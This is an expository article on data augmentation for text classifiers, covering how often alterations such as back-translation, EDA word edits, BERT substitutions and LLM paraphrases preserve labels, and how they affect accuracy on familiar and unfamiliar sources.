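SpecAugment's time masks can hide words that remain in the transcript, but this does less damage than a wrong label on a text. If a mask hides "not" in a sentence of 20 words, the other 19 still match the audio, and the transcript is still a true record of what the speaker said. A text usually has only one label, so if that is wrong, the whole example trains the classifier to give the wrong answer.

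### How wrong labels add up

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples in two classes, and 2% of the labels are wrong. An engineer adds one altered copy of each example, and the alteration has a 12% chance of changing the correct label. If $e$ is the original error rate and $f$ the chance of a flip, the share of copies with a wrong label is

$$e(1-f)+(1-e)f = 0.02\times 0.88+0.98\times 0.12\approx 0.135$$

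The first term covers wrong labels that stayed wrong, and the second covers correct labels that the alteration made wrong. (With two classes, an alteration that flips the true class makes a wrong label correct.) About 135 of the copies and 20 of the originals have wrong labels, or 155 of the 2,000 examples (7.8%). With four copies of each original, the rate would be 11.2%.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Imagine a classifier that has learned how often texts of a certain kind carry the label "positive", and answers "positive" if the figure is over 50%. Let $p$ be the share of those texts that really are positive. If 12% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, the classifier sees a positive label with frequency

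$$0.88\,p+0.12\,(1-p)$$

This is over 50% exactly when $p$ is. Given enough data, the errors make the classifier less confident but don't change its answers.

If the same number of errors all fall in one class of a balanced training set, 24% of the positive texts carry the label "negative" and all the negative texts are labeled correctly. Positive labels then appear with frequency $0.76\,p$, which exceeds 50% only when $p$ is above 66%. The classifier therefore gives the wrong answer for every kind of text with $p$ between 50% and 66%, and more data with the same pattern of errors won't help.

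Word deletion could easily produce one-sided errors. If reviewers write "not good" more often than "not bad", deleting "not" will create more favourable sentences labelled "negative" than unfavourable ones labelled "positive". These errors also cluster on particular phrases, so the classifier would be trained repeatedly on negative examples containing "good".

### How often labels change

Wei and Zou checked their method by plotting a trained network's internal representations of original and altered sentences. The altered sentences lay close to the originals, so they concluded that most of the original labels still applied. But a network that is insensitive to the word "not" would also place a sentence close to a copy with "not" deleted, even if the deletion changed the correct label.

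In *Can vectors read minds better than experts?*, Kovatchev, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead had two trained human annotators rescore 165 altered answers for each of seven augmentation methods. The original answers were children's responses to questions about what characters in stories and films think and feel, each scored 0, 1 or 2.

| Alteration | Score unchanged | Incoherent |
|---|---:|---:|
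| Opening phrase such as "I think" | 96% | 1% |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 94.5% | 3.5% |
| Synonyms chosen by experts for each question | 94% | 2% |
| Synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | 83% | 10% |
| Similar words by FastText vectors | 77% | 10% |
| Paraphrases from the PPDB database | 73% | 12% |
| Similar words by GloVe vectors | 68% | 17% |

The annotators agreed on only 87% of the answers, so the small losses in the top three rows may be ordinary disagreement about scores. The losses in the bottom rows are too large to be explained that way. FastText and GloVe learn from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "happy" and "sad" appear in much the same contexts.

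Every method still improved the automatic scoring system, although the two based on word vectors helped least. Pluščec and Šnajder likewise report that safer methods don't always give better classifiers. In their example, random swaps and deletions, which they count as unsafe, help more than synonyms, which they count as fairly safe. The table suggests that synonyms may be less safe than they say, at least when software picks them without regard to context.

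Most of the available rates at which back-translated and generated texts keep their labels come from classifiers. In *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020) trained a BERT classifier on all the labelled data for each of three tasks and counted how often it gave an altered text the intended label. They had produced the altered texts with three pretrained language models, BERT, BART and GPT-2, each fine-tuned on ten examples per class.

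| Alteration | Film reviews | Voice-assistant requests | Question types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wei and Zou's word edits | 95.0% | 97.1% | 87.2% |
| Back-translation through German | 96.7% | 97.1% | 94.9% |
| BERT replaces words | 96.7% | 97.8% | 94.3% |
| BART rewrites stretches of text | 90.7% | 93.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-2 continues from the first three words | 68.3% | 92.5% | 60.8% |
| *Classifier's accuracy on real held-out text* | *91.9%* | *99.0%* | *94.1%* |

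These rates are probably too high for the milder alterations. The classifier was trained on the full data sets, which included the original texts and their labels, so it could easily match a near-copy to the original's label. On film reviews, its predictions agreed with the labels of back-translated text more often than with those of real held-out text, which should not happen if the originals had no influence on its predictions.

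Back-translation can also score well on preserving labels by changing very little, but a duplicate adds nothing to the training data. In experiments in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024), 80% of the back-translated samples were duplicates, possibly because the translation went through only one other language.

Attacks on classifiers suggest how often edits change a text's label in the worst case. For *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of such attacks, crowd workers rated texts that software had edited to make a classifier change its answer. The original label still held for about 81% of the texts from abuse-detection data but for only 48% to 52% of the sentiment texts. Selecting edits that change a classifier's answer favours those that change the meaning, since a good classifier should change its answer when the sentiment changes. The abuse labels may have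 held more often because a hostile message often contains more than one hostile word.

Results from GPT-2, released in 2019, are a poor guide to current language models, which follow instructions far better. But researchers now ask these models for larger changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transplant Then Regenerate*, had DeepSeek-V3 invent a passage before and after each training text, then write a new text to fit between them. By an automatic measure, the new film reviews differed in meaning from the originals about twice as much as back-translations did. Adding them to a very small training set raised accuracy from 52.3% to 67.1%, slightly more than adding real reviews did (65.4%), so most of the labels were probably right. When the task was to classify questions by type, adding real questions gave an accuracy of 74.3%, against 60.9% for generated ones. Wrong labels could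 explain that gap, but so could a lack of variety in the generated questions.

### Conditioning, filtering and soft labels

Class-conditional generation gives the model the label that the new text should have. Without the label, a language model can turn "a small impact with a big movie", an example from Kumar and his co-authors, into "a small movie with a big impact", which is praise. To prevent this, they put the label in front of every training text when fine-tuning the generator, so that it learns to write text that matches the label.

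The generator learns what the labels mean from the same few examples as the classifier, which limits how reliable it can be. Even with the label in its prompt, GPT-2 produced text that matched the label only 61% to 68% of the time on two of the three tasks. Also adding the first three words of a real example to the prompt had already helped, but it made the output more like the original.

Filtering discards generated texts whose labels look doubtful. In *STA* (Wang, Fiz Pontiveros and colleagues, 2023), one model learns both to write a text for a given label and to label a given text. It generates five times as many examples as needed and keeps the 20% with the highest model confidence in the intended label. On four classification tasks with 5 to 100 real examples per class, the filter added about 6.4 points of accuracy on average according to the results tables, though the paper's text gives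 9.3. The gain was large with very little data and small with more. With 100 film reviews per class, accuracy was 85.8% without augmentation, 85.7% with unfiltered examples and 87.2% with filtered ones.

The filter keeps the examples that are easiest for the model. An ironic rave or a complaint in unfamiliar slang gets a low score even if its label is right, and those are the examples that might prepare a classifier for a new register. Pluščec and Šnajder describe an earlier filter that kept only the texts on which the original classifier was most confident. It made the classifier harder to attack but no more accurate, as one would expect if the classifier already labelled those texts correctly. A filter also keeps mislabelled examples if the model is confident in the wrong label. The test examples in *STA* came from the same data sets as the training examples, so the results can't show whether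 the filter lowers accuracy under natural shift.

With *soft labels*, the engineer keeps the doubtful examples but reduces their effect on training. If an alteration has a 12% chance of changing the label, the engineer can train on "88% positive, 12% negative" instead of "positive". Examples whose labels changed then do less damage, but the model also learns less from those whose labels didn't change, and someone has to estimate the 12%. The probabilities can also come from a model. Pluščec and Šnajder describe MixText, which labels an unlabelled document by averaging a classifier's predictions for the document and several back-translations of it. Averaging limits the effect of one bad translation, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the classifier makes on every version.

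### Changing the label on purpose

In counterfactual augmentation, a person deliberately edits a text just enough to change its correct label, and the edited text goes into the training set with the new label.

Kaushik and his co-authors wanted to stop classifiers from relying on words that happen to go with a label. In their film reviews, "romantic" was a sign of a positive review and "horror" of a negative one. They paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of each review without making unnecessary changes. A worker who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one leaves "horror" in place, so the word appears once with each label and no longer predicts either. Workers earned 65 cents per review, which took about five minutes, and the whole project, including a similar collection for entailment, cost $10,778.

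The table compares BERT trained on 1,700 reviews and their 1,700 edited versions with BERT trained on 3,400 unedited reviews.

| Training reviews | Film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original and edited | 88.5% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |
| Original only | 90.2% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

With training sets of the same size, accuracy fell slightly on film reviews but rose by 3.6 to 5.1 points on the three unfamiliar sources. This is strong evidence of effective robustness under natural shift.

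Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) got a different result for entailment in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They used the same project's entailment collection, which has 1,700 original sentence pairs and 6,600 edited ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pretraining, and tested it on MNLI, whose sentences come from ten other sources. Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals helped, but 8,300 ordinary pairs worked at least as well. Minimal edits repeat most of the original wording, and the counterfactual set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set. Other research suggests that an edit takes a worker as long as writing a new pair, in which case there is no obvious reason to pay for edits.

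*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose the premise is "Two children are eating pizza", and the worker changes "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking". The verb changes along with the label, while "two" appears with both labels and looks as irrelevant as "horror" did in the film reviews. A classifier trained on such pairs may then miss the contradiction in "The three children are eating". Joshi and He prove that, in a simplified linear model, counterfactuals do more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

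Their experiments show the same effect. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples in which workers had changed the label only by inserting words. Its accuracy on other insertions was 79.3%, compared with 74.9% after training on 1,400 ordinary examples, but its accuracy on edits that involved negation was 55.0%, compared with 69.3%. Using more kinds of edit, with the size of the training set fixed, improved accuracy on MNLI. With the full variety of edits, counterfactuals gave higher accuracy than ordinary examples only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Stronger pretraining also removed the benefit. Counterfactuals raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

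The edits also strengthened an existing, misleading link between negation and contradiction, because workers often created a contradiction by adding a word such as "not". On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training with counterfactuals and 63.3% after training without them. Huang and his co-authors had also found lower accuracy with counterfactuals on a negation test, even compared with training on the 1,700 originals alone.

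Joshi and He's argument may also explain why editing film reviews worked so well. Changing one word can reverse the relation between two short sentences, but to reverse a whole review, a worker has to change nearly every opinion in it, or the review will contradict itself. The edits to reviews therefore cover much more of what determines the label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write counterfactuals with larger changes to the wording. In some settings, these produced better sentiment classifiers than the human edits did, on both familiar and unfamiliar sources.

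## Back-translation and paraphrase

A paraphrase rewords a whole sentence but keeps its meaning, so the original label should still apply. For years, engineers mostly produced paraphrases by using software to translate a sentence into another language and back. Large language models can now paraphrase a text directly. With both methods, engineers hope that a classifier trained on several wordings of each text will depend less on wording typical of the source of the original texts.

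### One sentence, there and back

*QAGAN* (2022), a project on question answering across domains, gives an example of back-translation that starts with "a tiny girl the size of the old woman's thumb". The engineer picks a *pivot language*, here German, and one model translates the phrase into it, perhaps as "ein kleines Mädchen, so groß wie der Daumen der alten Frau". A second model translates that back into English as "a little girl the size of the thumb of the old woman". "Tiny" has weakened to "little". The word order probably changed because German usually puts such a possessor after the thing possessed.

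How back-translation changes a text depends on the pivot language. Russian has no articles, for example, so translating back into English may swap "a" and "the". *A Data-centric Framework for Improving Domain-specific Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2023) tried 25 pivot settings, including Spanish, Finnish and Kinyarwanda. For the back-translation baseline in *Transplant Then Regenerate*, Wang and colleagues used a different pivot for each new version of a text.

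The engineer also has to decide how each model picks its words. At every step, a translation model gives a probability to each possible next word. *Beam search* keeps the few most probable partial sentences, extends each by a word, and again keeps only the best. *QANet* (2018), an early use of back-translation to paraphrase training data for question answering, kept the $k$ best French translations of each text and the $k$ best English translations of each of those. This gives $k^2$ paraphrases, or 25 if $k$ is 5. But the most probable translations tend to resemble one another, and Lee, Kim and Kang note in *Back-Translated Task-Adaptive Pretraining* (2021) that beam search often returns almost the original sentence.

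*Sampling* draws each word at random according to its probability. Suppose the second model gives "little" a probability of 50%, "small" 30%, "tiny" 15%, and all other words 5% between them. Beam search would probably choose "little" every time. Lee and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable words, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a set total, in this case 95%. Here it would choose "small" or "tiny" 47% of the time and would never choose a word from the last 5%.

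Finally, the engineer discards exact copies and likely mistranslations. *QAGAN* scored candidates by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and dropped those that strayed from the original. It also dropped passages that no longer contained the answer to the question after translation.

### The original use in translation

Back-translation began as a way to train translation systems. An English-to-German system learns from pairs of translated sentences, which are scarce, but untranslated German text is plentiful. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, machine-translated this text into English and added the resulting pairs to the training data. This raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, by 2.8 to 3.7 points between English and German and by 2.1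 to 3.4 points from Turkish to English. Burlot and Yvon (2019), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, confirmed that the method is very effective, and *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026) applies it to large language models for languages with little translated text.

Back-translation's success in machine translation is weak evidence for using it to paraphrase a classifier's training data. Sennrich and colleagues added human-written German sentences that their system had never seen. If such sentences come from a new domain, the system learns how people write there, and fine-tuning on in-domain text brought further gains. Paraphrasing starts from sentences already in the training set, so anything new comes from the translation models, which have no information about where the classifier will be used.

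### Consistency training

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, found a way to use back-translation on text that nobody has labelled. Their method, UDA, trains a classifier to give the same answer for a text and its paraphrase, whatever that answer is. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim L}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim U}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x\sim q(\hat x\mid x)}\Big[\text{CE}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat x)\big)\Big]$$

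The first term is the ordinary loss on the labelled texts $L$. The second, the *consistency loss*, compares the classifier's predictions for a text $x$ from the unlabelled collection $U$ and for a sampled paraphrase $\hat x$. CE is cross-entropy, which grows as the second prediction moves away from the first, and $\lambda$, usually 1, scales this term. $\tilde\theta$ is a fixed copy of the weights, so training moves only the prediction for the paraphrase, towards the prediction for the original.

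Suppose the classifier gives an unlabelled film review a 90% chance of being positive and its paraphrase only 60%. The consistency loss is

$$-(0.9\ln 0.6+0.1\ln 0.4)\approx 0.55$$

It would fall to about 0.33 if the classifier also gave the paraphrase 90%. If the review is actually negative, this step spreads the mistake to the paraphrase.

Xie and colleagues translated text into French and back with random sampling, because they found that varied paraphrases mattered. The table gives error rates with 20 labelled IMDb film reviews and with 2,500 labelled Yelp reviews, which the classifier sorts by star rating.

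| Starting model | IMDb, labels only | IMDb, with UDA | Yelp, labels only | Yelp, with UDA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained Transformer | 43.3% | 25.2% | 50.8% | 41.4% |
| BERT (large) | 11.7% | 4.8% | 38.9% | 33.5% |
| BERT (large), further pretrained on in-domain text | 6.5% | 4.2% | 32.4% | 32.1% |

With 20 labels and UDA, BERT came close to the 4.5% error rate it had after training on all 25,000 labelled IMDb reviews. But the last row suggests that much of the benefit comes from the unlabelled reviews themselves. After BERT had pretrained on in-domain text, UDA lowered the Yelp error rate by only 0.3 points, compared with 5.4 points without that pretraining. On IMDb, UDA still removed about a third of the remaining errors.

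The theory behind UDA also depends on in-domain text. Imagine a line between any two texts if paraphrasing can turn one into the other. The lines divide the collection into separate groups, and if paraphrasing preserves labels, one labelled example is enough to label its whole group. Ordinary augmentation carries the label only to direct paraphrases of the labelled example, while the consistency loss can carry it from neighbour to neighbour. If a share $P_i$ of the texts falls in group $i$, the chance of failing to label a new text after seeing $m$ labelled examples is

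$$\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)^m$$

With 100 groups of equal size and 20 labels, this is 82%. If better paraphrases merge them into 10 groups, it falls to 12%.

The argument assumes that every paraphrase could have come from the same source as the unlabelled texts. A chain of paraphrases linking film reviews will rarely lead to a tweet about a phone, so the argument gives little reason to expect UDA to improve results on tweets. Adding unlabelled tweets might connect the two domains, but Xie and colleagues warn that out-of-domain text can lower accuracy because its mix of classes differs. They therefore keep only the examples that a classifier trained on in-domain data labels most confidently. Like the confidence filters for generated text, this one probably discards the least familiar examples, which here are the tweets least like film reviews. Xie and colleagues tested the filter only on images, and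 their text benchmarks are all in-distribution.

### Tests on unfamiliar sources

Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested back-translation under domain shift in *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*. They entered a competition in which a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. They trained their model on six data sets and also tested it on six others, including biomedical questions, school textbooks and reading exams.

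They paraphrased questions and passages by translating them into German and back, then added the altered pairs to the training data of XLNet, a large pretrained Transformer. In some runs they chose pairs at random, and in others favoured pairs that their best model had answered badly. The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the predicted and correct answers.

| Chance of paraphrasing question / passage | Choice of examples | Six training sources | Six unfamiliar sources |
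|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 82.1 | 68.1 |
| 20% / 40% | Random | 82.6 | 67.5 |
| 40% / 40% | Random | 82.0 | 66.9 |
| 40% / 40% | Strongly favouring hard examples | 81.1 | 65.6 |

The second row shows the best result with back-translation on both kinds of source, a gain of 0.4 points on the training sources and a loss of 0.5 on the unfamiliar ones, which is the opposite of effective robustness. All 12 augmented models that Longpre and colleagues report scored below the unaugmented one on the unfamiliar sources. However, all 12 comparisons use the same baseline, apparently from a single training run, so if that run was lucky, they would all make back-translation look worse than it is. Still, these 12 were the best settings from a wider search, so a substantial benefit is unlikely to have been missed.

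Longpre and colleagues offer two explanations. A large pretrained model may have already learned the variations in wording that paraphrases would teach it, and the six data sets may already be varied enough. The first explanation fits their observation that back-translation slightly improved the smaller BERT model. A third possible explanation, specific to this task, is mislabeled answers. Translation often changes the words of the answer, and when the original answer had disappeared, the researchers marked the stretch of the new passage with the most similar spelling, which must sometimes have been wrong. Sentiment classification avoids this problem because its labels apply to the whole text, so the result may understate how much back-translation helps text classification.

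Other changes to the training data did help. Models first trained on all six sources did better almost everywhere, including on the unfamiliar sources, than those trained on one. Long passages have to be cut into segments, and training on the segments without the answer as well as those with it raised a smaller XLNet's score on the unfamiliar sources from 59.6 to 61.2.

Lee and colleagues avoided the problem of labels by using the paraphrases only in pretraining, before the classifier learns any labels. They started from BERT or RoBERTa and continued its pretraining by training it to predict hidden words in the task's own texts. They then generated 20 paraphrases of each sentence by translating it into German and back, and continued the pretraining on those. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the original texts and labels. A paraphrase that changes "good" to "bad" does little harm because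 it is never paired with the original's label.

With 5,000 IMDb reviews, BERT's accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 93.0% with extra pretraining on the reviews and 93.3% with the paraphrases added. On SST-2, another collection of film reviews, the figures were 91.0%, 90.6% and 92.4%. Most other gains over pretraining on the original texts were under one percentage point. When Lee and colleagues pretrained for longer on the original IMDb reviews, accuracy fell to 92.8%, so more pretraining does not explain the gain on IMDb.

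They also claim better robustness, but they tested it only on synthetic shift, with no text from another source. They replaced words in the test texts with synonyms, scrambled characters, changed details such as place names, and back-translated the texts in two ways. Both back-translations used the same translation model that had produced the training paraphrases, so improvement on them was almost guaranteed. The method also did better than ordinary pretraining on the other alterations.

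### What a round trip does to register

Suppose someone writes "ngl that ending was kinda mid" about a film. A good translator would produce something like "Ehrlich gesagt war das Ende eher mittelmäßig", which translates back into English as "To be honest, the ending was rather mediocre". The meaning and the sentiment label stay the same, but the text no longer looks like a chat message.

There are good reasons to expect this pull towards standard written language. Translation models learn mostly from text that somebody has translated, and people seldom translate chat. Longpre's team trained theirs on data from a news translation competition. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, add that translation models tend to favour frequent words, which would remove rare slang. If the pull is real, back-translation can't prepare a classifier trained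 on edited prose for slang or transcribed speech, because it almost never turns a formal sentence into an informal one. But it might help a classifier trained on chat handle letters.

Radliński and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect. They paraphrased Reddit comments that express rare emotions such as grief and relief, using ten pivot languages for each translation system. The table gives the average ratio of new to original length, the share of the two texts' combined vocabulary that appears in only one of them, and an automatic score for similarity of meaning, where 1 means identical.

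| Method | Length ratio | Words not shared | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Back-translation, DeepL | 1.01 | 50% | 0.87 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 | 1.09 | 58% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation, MarianMT | 1.97 | 80% | 0.48 |
| Direct paraphrase, GPT-4 | 1.25 | 82% | 0.70 |
| Direct paraphrase, GPT-3.5 | 1.41 | 82% | 0.70 |

The direct paraphrases are 25% to 41% longer than the comments. The models may have made the writing more formal by spelling out abbreviations and restoring dropped words, or they may have added padding. DeepL's versions are almost the same length as the originals, which is not evidence for or against a shift towards formal writing. None of these measures detects register. For example, the vocabulary score changes by the same amount whether "kinda" is replaced with "rather" or the reverse.

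There is good reason to suspect that back-translation pushes text towards standard language, but without a direct test, the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could count contractions, slang and non-standard spellings before and after back-translation, or have people rate the formality of both versions.

The table also shows why someone should read a sample of the output. MarianMT, a family of freely available translation models, lengthened the average comment from 12 words to only 14, so the ratio of 1.97 must come from a few short comments that became far longer. Back-translation with GPT-4-turbo had a similarity score of 0.15, so low that many of the outputs can hardly have been translations.

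### Rewriting by large language models

The engineer can ask a large language model for five paraphrases of a text, or for new texts with a given label. She can also ask for a particular style, which a translation system doesn't usually allow, but the model may not produce it. Radliński and colleagues told their model to vary slang, tone and structure, yet the sample output they print is nearly all standard English, such as "Embarrassment can turn your face as red as a tomato."

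*LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, the largest comparison of accuracy and cost, fine-tuned classifiers 267,300 times on six data sets. It compared paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with back-translation and with BERT's word insertions and replacements. Among the older methods, BERT insertion was best in 56% of cases and back-translation in 26%, so the main comparison is between BERT insertion and LLM paraphrases.

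Paraphrases had a clear advantage only with 5 to 20 original texts per class, where accuracy was 2% to 11% higher in relative terms under ordinary fine-tuning. With 30 or more, the advantage shrank to between 0.5% and 4%, and insertion was the better method in more of the comparisons. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the classifiers, most comparisons showed no significant difference. All the tests were in-distribution. Producing 15 versions of each of 100 texts per class cost about $0.30 with insertion, $3 with back-translation and $5 with a language model. These prices are from 2024, and language models have changed a lot since then.

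Radliński and colleagues found that paraphrasing and back-translation produced classifiers as good as, or better than, those trained on new comments written by GPT models. They included a control that many studies lack, duplicating the rare comments without changing them. With three copies, F1 on the five rare emotions rose from 0.21 to 0.33 for one of their two classifiers. When classes are this unequal, a gain over no augmentation may come from training on the rare classes more often rather than from the new wording.

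For languages with less text online, the choice of method seems to depend on the task. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, compared new sentences from Gemini 2.5 Flash with back-translation through English for two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. Their models label individual words instead of whole texts. In Fongbe, Gemini's sentences lowered F1 for finding names from 84.2% to 82.4% but raised accuracy for parts of speech from 85.4% to 85.8%. Back-translation made no difference to names and lowered accuracy for parts of speech to 85.1%. Adjovi and colleagues say the same Gemini data had opposite effects on the two tasks, although they prompted Gemini separately for each. They ran each setting only twice, so apart from the drop on names, the differences are too small to mean much.

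In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) provide the most relevant test under domain shift. They took 20 texts per class from each of seven data sets and had three small language models either paraphrase them or write new texts with the same label. They trained RoBERTa on the resulting data and tested it both in-distribution and on data from another source for the same task. For example, they trained a classifier on tweets and tested it on Yelp reviews.

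Across 63 combinations of data set, language model and random sample, paraphrasing gave the best in-distribution result in 47, while generating new texts gave the best out-of-distribution result in 42. Including examples in the prompt also favoured in-distribution performance. Prompts without examples never gave the best in-distribution result but gave the best out-of-distribution result in 10 cases. Prompts with randomly chosen training examples were best in 20 cases in-distribution and 6 out-of-distribution. Cegin and colleagues suggest that examples bias the language model towards the training data, which helps on similar texts and hurts on others.

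Back-translation is limited because a paraphrase of a tweet keeps the tweet's subject, whereas a language model asked for a new negative text can write about something else, such as a restaurant. That text draws on some of the breadth of the model's training data, so generation partly serves to add more varied data. The language models' training data may also have included the public test sets, as Cegin and colleagues acknowledge.

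The counts show which method won but not by how much, and the 63 cases are not independent because they share seven data sets. For each method, the count uses whichever prompt did best on the test data, which an engineer couldn't know in advance. On Yelp the pattern reversed, with paraphrases better out-of-distribution and new texts better in-distribution. The experiment didn't include back-translation, so it can't show whether a language model's paraphrases prepare a classifier for a new domain better than translating text into German and back.

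## Editing individual words

Changing a few words in a sentence takes less computation than rewriting the whole sentence through back-translation or paraphrasing. A short program can make the changes at random, or a pretrained language model can generate words that fit the context.

### Four random edits

Wei and Zou's Easy Data Augmentation (EDA) makes each new copy of a sentence with one of four operations. The table shows each operation applied to a line from a film review.

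| Operation | Procedure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life |
| Synonym replacement | Replace *n* random words with random synonyms | A lamentable, superior human comedy … the backward road of life |
| Random insertion | *n* times, put a synonym of a random word in a random position | … played out on funniness the back roads of life |
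| Random swap | *n* times, exchange two random words | … played out on roads back the of life |
| Random deletion | Remove each word with probability *p* | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life |

The synonyms come from WordNet. EDA never picks stop words (very common words such as "the") for replacement or insertion. For a sentence of $l$ words, $n=\alpha l$ and $p=\alpha$. At the recommended $\alpha$ of 5% to 10%, a sentence of 13 words gets about one change, fewer than in most of these examples. A weakness of the method is that it picks synonyms without identifying which sense of a word the writer meant, which is how "back" became "backward" in "backward road".

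Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks with two older kinds of network, a recurrent network (LSTM) and a convolutional network (CNN). With 500 training examples, EDA raised average accuracy from 75.3% to 79.1% for the LSTM and from 78.6% to 80.7% for the CNN. With the full training sets, the gains were only 0.9 and 0.5 points.

Each operation helped on its own, and deletion gave the largest gains when it removed few words. EDA can produce phrases such as "on roads back the of life", which hardly anyone would write, so training on them is unlikely to prepare a classifier for a new kind of writer. The edits probably act as a regulariser, in which case EDA should produce little effective robustness.

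### Words chosen by a language model

BERT learns in pretraining to guess hidden words from the words on both sides, so it can also suggest replacements. Wu, Lv and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick a labelled sentence and mask one or two of its words at random.
2. Have BERT estimate the probability of every word in its vocabulary for each gap.
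3. Fill the gaps with words that BERT predicts, and add the new sentence to the training data with the original label.

In "this actor is good", BERT might replace "good" with "bad", which fits the gap just as well but makes the label wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore gave BERT the label as well. BERT's input normally includes a marker that distinguishes the first sentence of a pair from the second. They replaced it with a marker for the label and fine-tuned BERT on the labelled sentences. For a masked word $w_i$ in a sentence $S$ with label $y$, the model then estimates

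$$p\big(w_i \mid S\setminus\{w_i\},\, y\big)\quad\text{instead of}\quad p\big(w_i \mid S\setminus\{w_i\}\big)$$

A CNN's average accuracy over six tasks was 77.5% without augmentation, 77.5% with WordNet synonyms, 79.0% with replacements from BERT and 79.6% with replacements from a label-conditional version of BERT. The results for an LSTM were similar. Wu and colleagues took the first two figures from an earlier paper, so some of the improvement over them may come from differences in setup.

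A CNN trained on BERT's word substitutions picks up a little of what BERT learned in pretraining, such as which words fit the same context. A classifier that itself starts from BERT already has this knowledge, so the augmentation is less likely to help. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) warns that the label-conditional version may stop preserving labels when data is scarce, which is when engineers most want augmentation.

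### Corrupting and reconstructing a text

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, designed a method specifically for robustness to unfamiliar sources. They assume that natural texts occupy a small region, or manifold, within the space of all possible strings of words. Damaging a text moves it out of the region, and a language model can then bring it back to a different point nearby. For each training text $x$ with label $y$, the algorithm is:

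1. Choose a set percentage of the tokens at random. Mask 80% of these, replace 10% with random tokens and leave 10% unchanged. Call the result $x'$.
2. Have a pretrained model, in this case RoBERTa, reconstruct the text from $x'$, drawing words at random according to its predicted probabilities. Call the result $\hat x$.
3. Keep the label $y$, or have a classifier trained on the original data supply a new label for $\hat x$.
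4. Repeat until there are five new versions of each text, then train on the originals and the new versions together.

If SSMBA corrupts 45% of a 40-token review, it selects 18 tokens, masks about 14, replaces about two with random tokens and leaves about two unchanged. EDA makes far fewer changes. Conditional BERT chooses replacement words that fit the existing label, whereas SSMBA can assign a new label to the altered text. New labels from an inaccurate classifier made results worse, but soft labels from an accurate enough classifier worked better than the original labels.

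### Edits for models that are already pretrained

Wei and Zou expected EDA to do little for pretrained models such as BERT. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested this with EDA and back-translation in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* They used six data sets: two of film reviews (SST-2 and RT), and one each for subjective versus objective sentences (SUBJ), question types (TREC), similarity of meaning (STS-B) and entailment (MNLI). They fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 examples, and on a full set of 3,900 to 8,700 examples.

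Their version of EDA allowed only synonyms with the same part of speech, so the verb "back" in "to back the government" couldn't become the noun "rear". For back-translation, they translated each sentence into German, translated the German back into English six ways, and kept the version that differed most from the original.

Augmentation can look useful when the unaugmented model has badly chosen settings, so Longpre and colleagues tuned every option equally. For each model, data set, training size and augmentation, they tried 30 random combinations of settings three times each. They then trained the best combination with 20 random seeds, kept the ten runs with the highest validation accuracy, and averaged their test accuracy. When they doubled the number of combinations for BERT on SST-2, the advantage of augmentation changed by less than 0.2 points.

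The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two rows are Wei and Zou's results with EDA alone.

| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Full set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
| CNN | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

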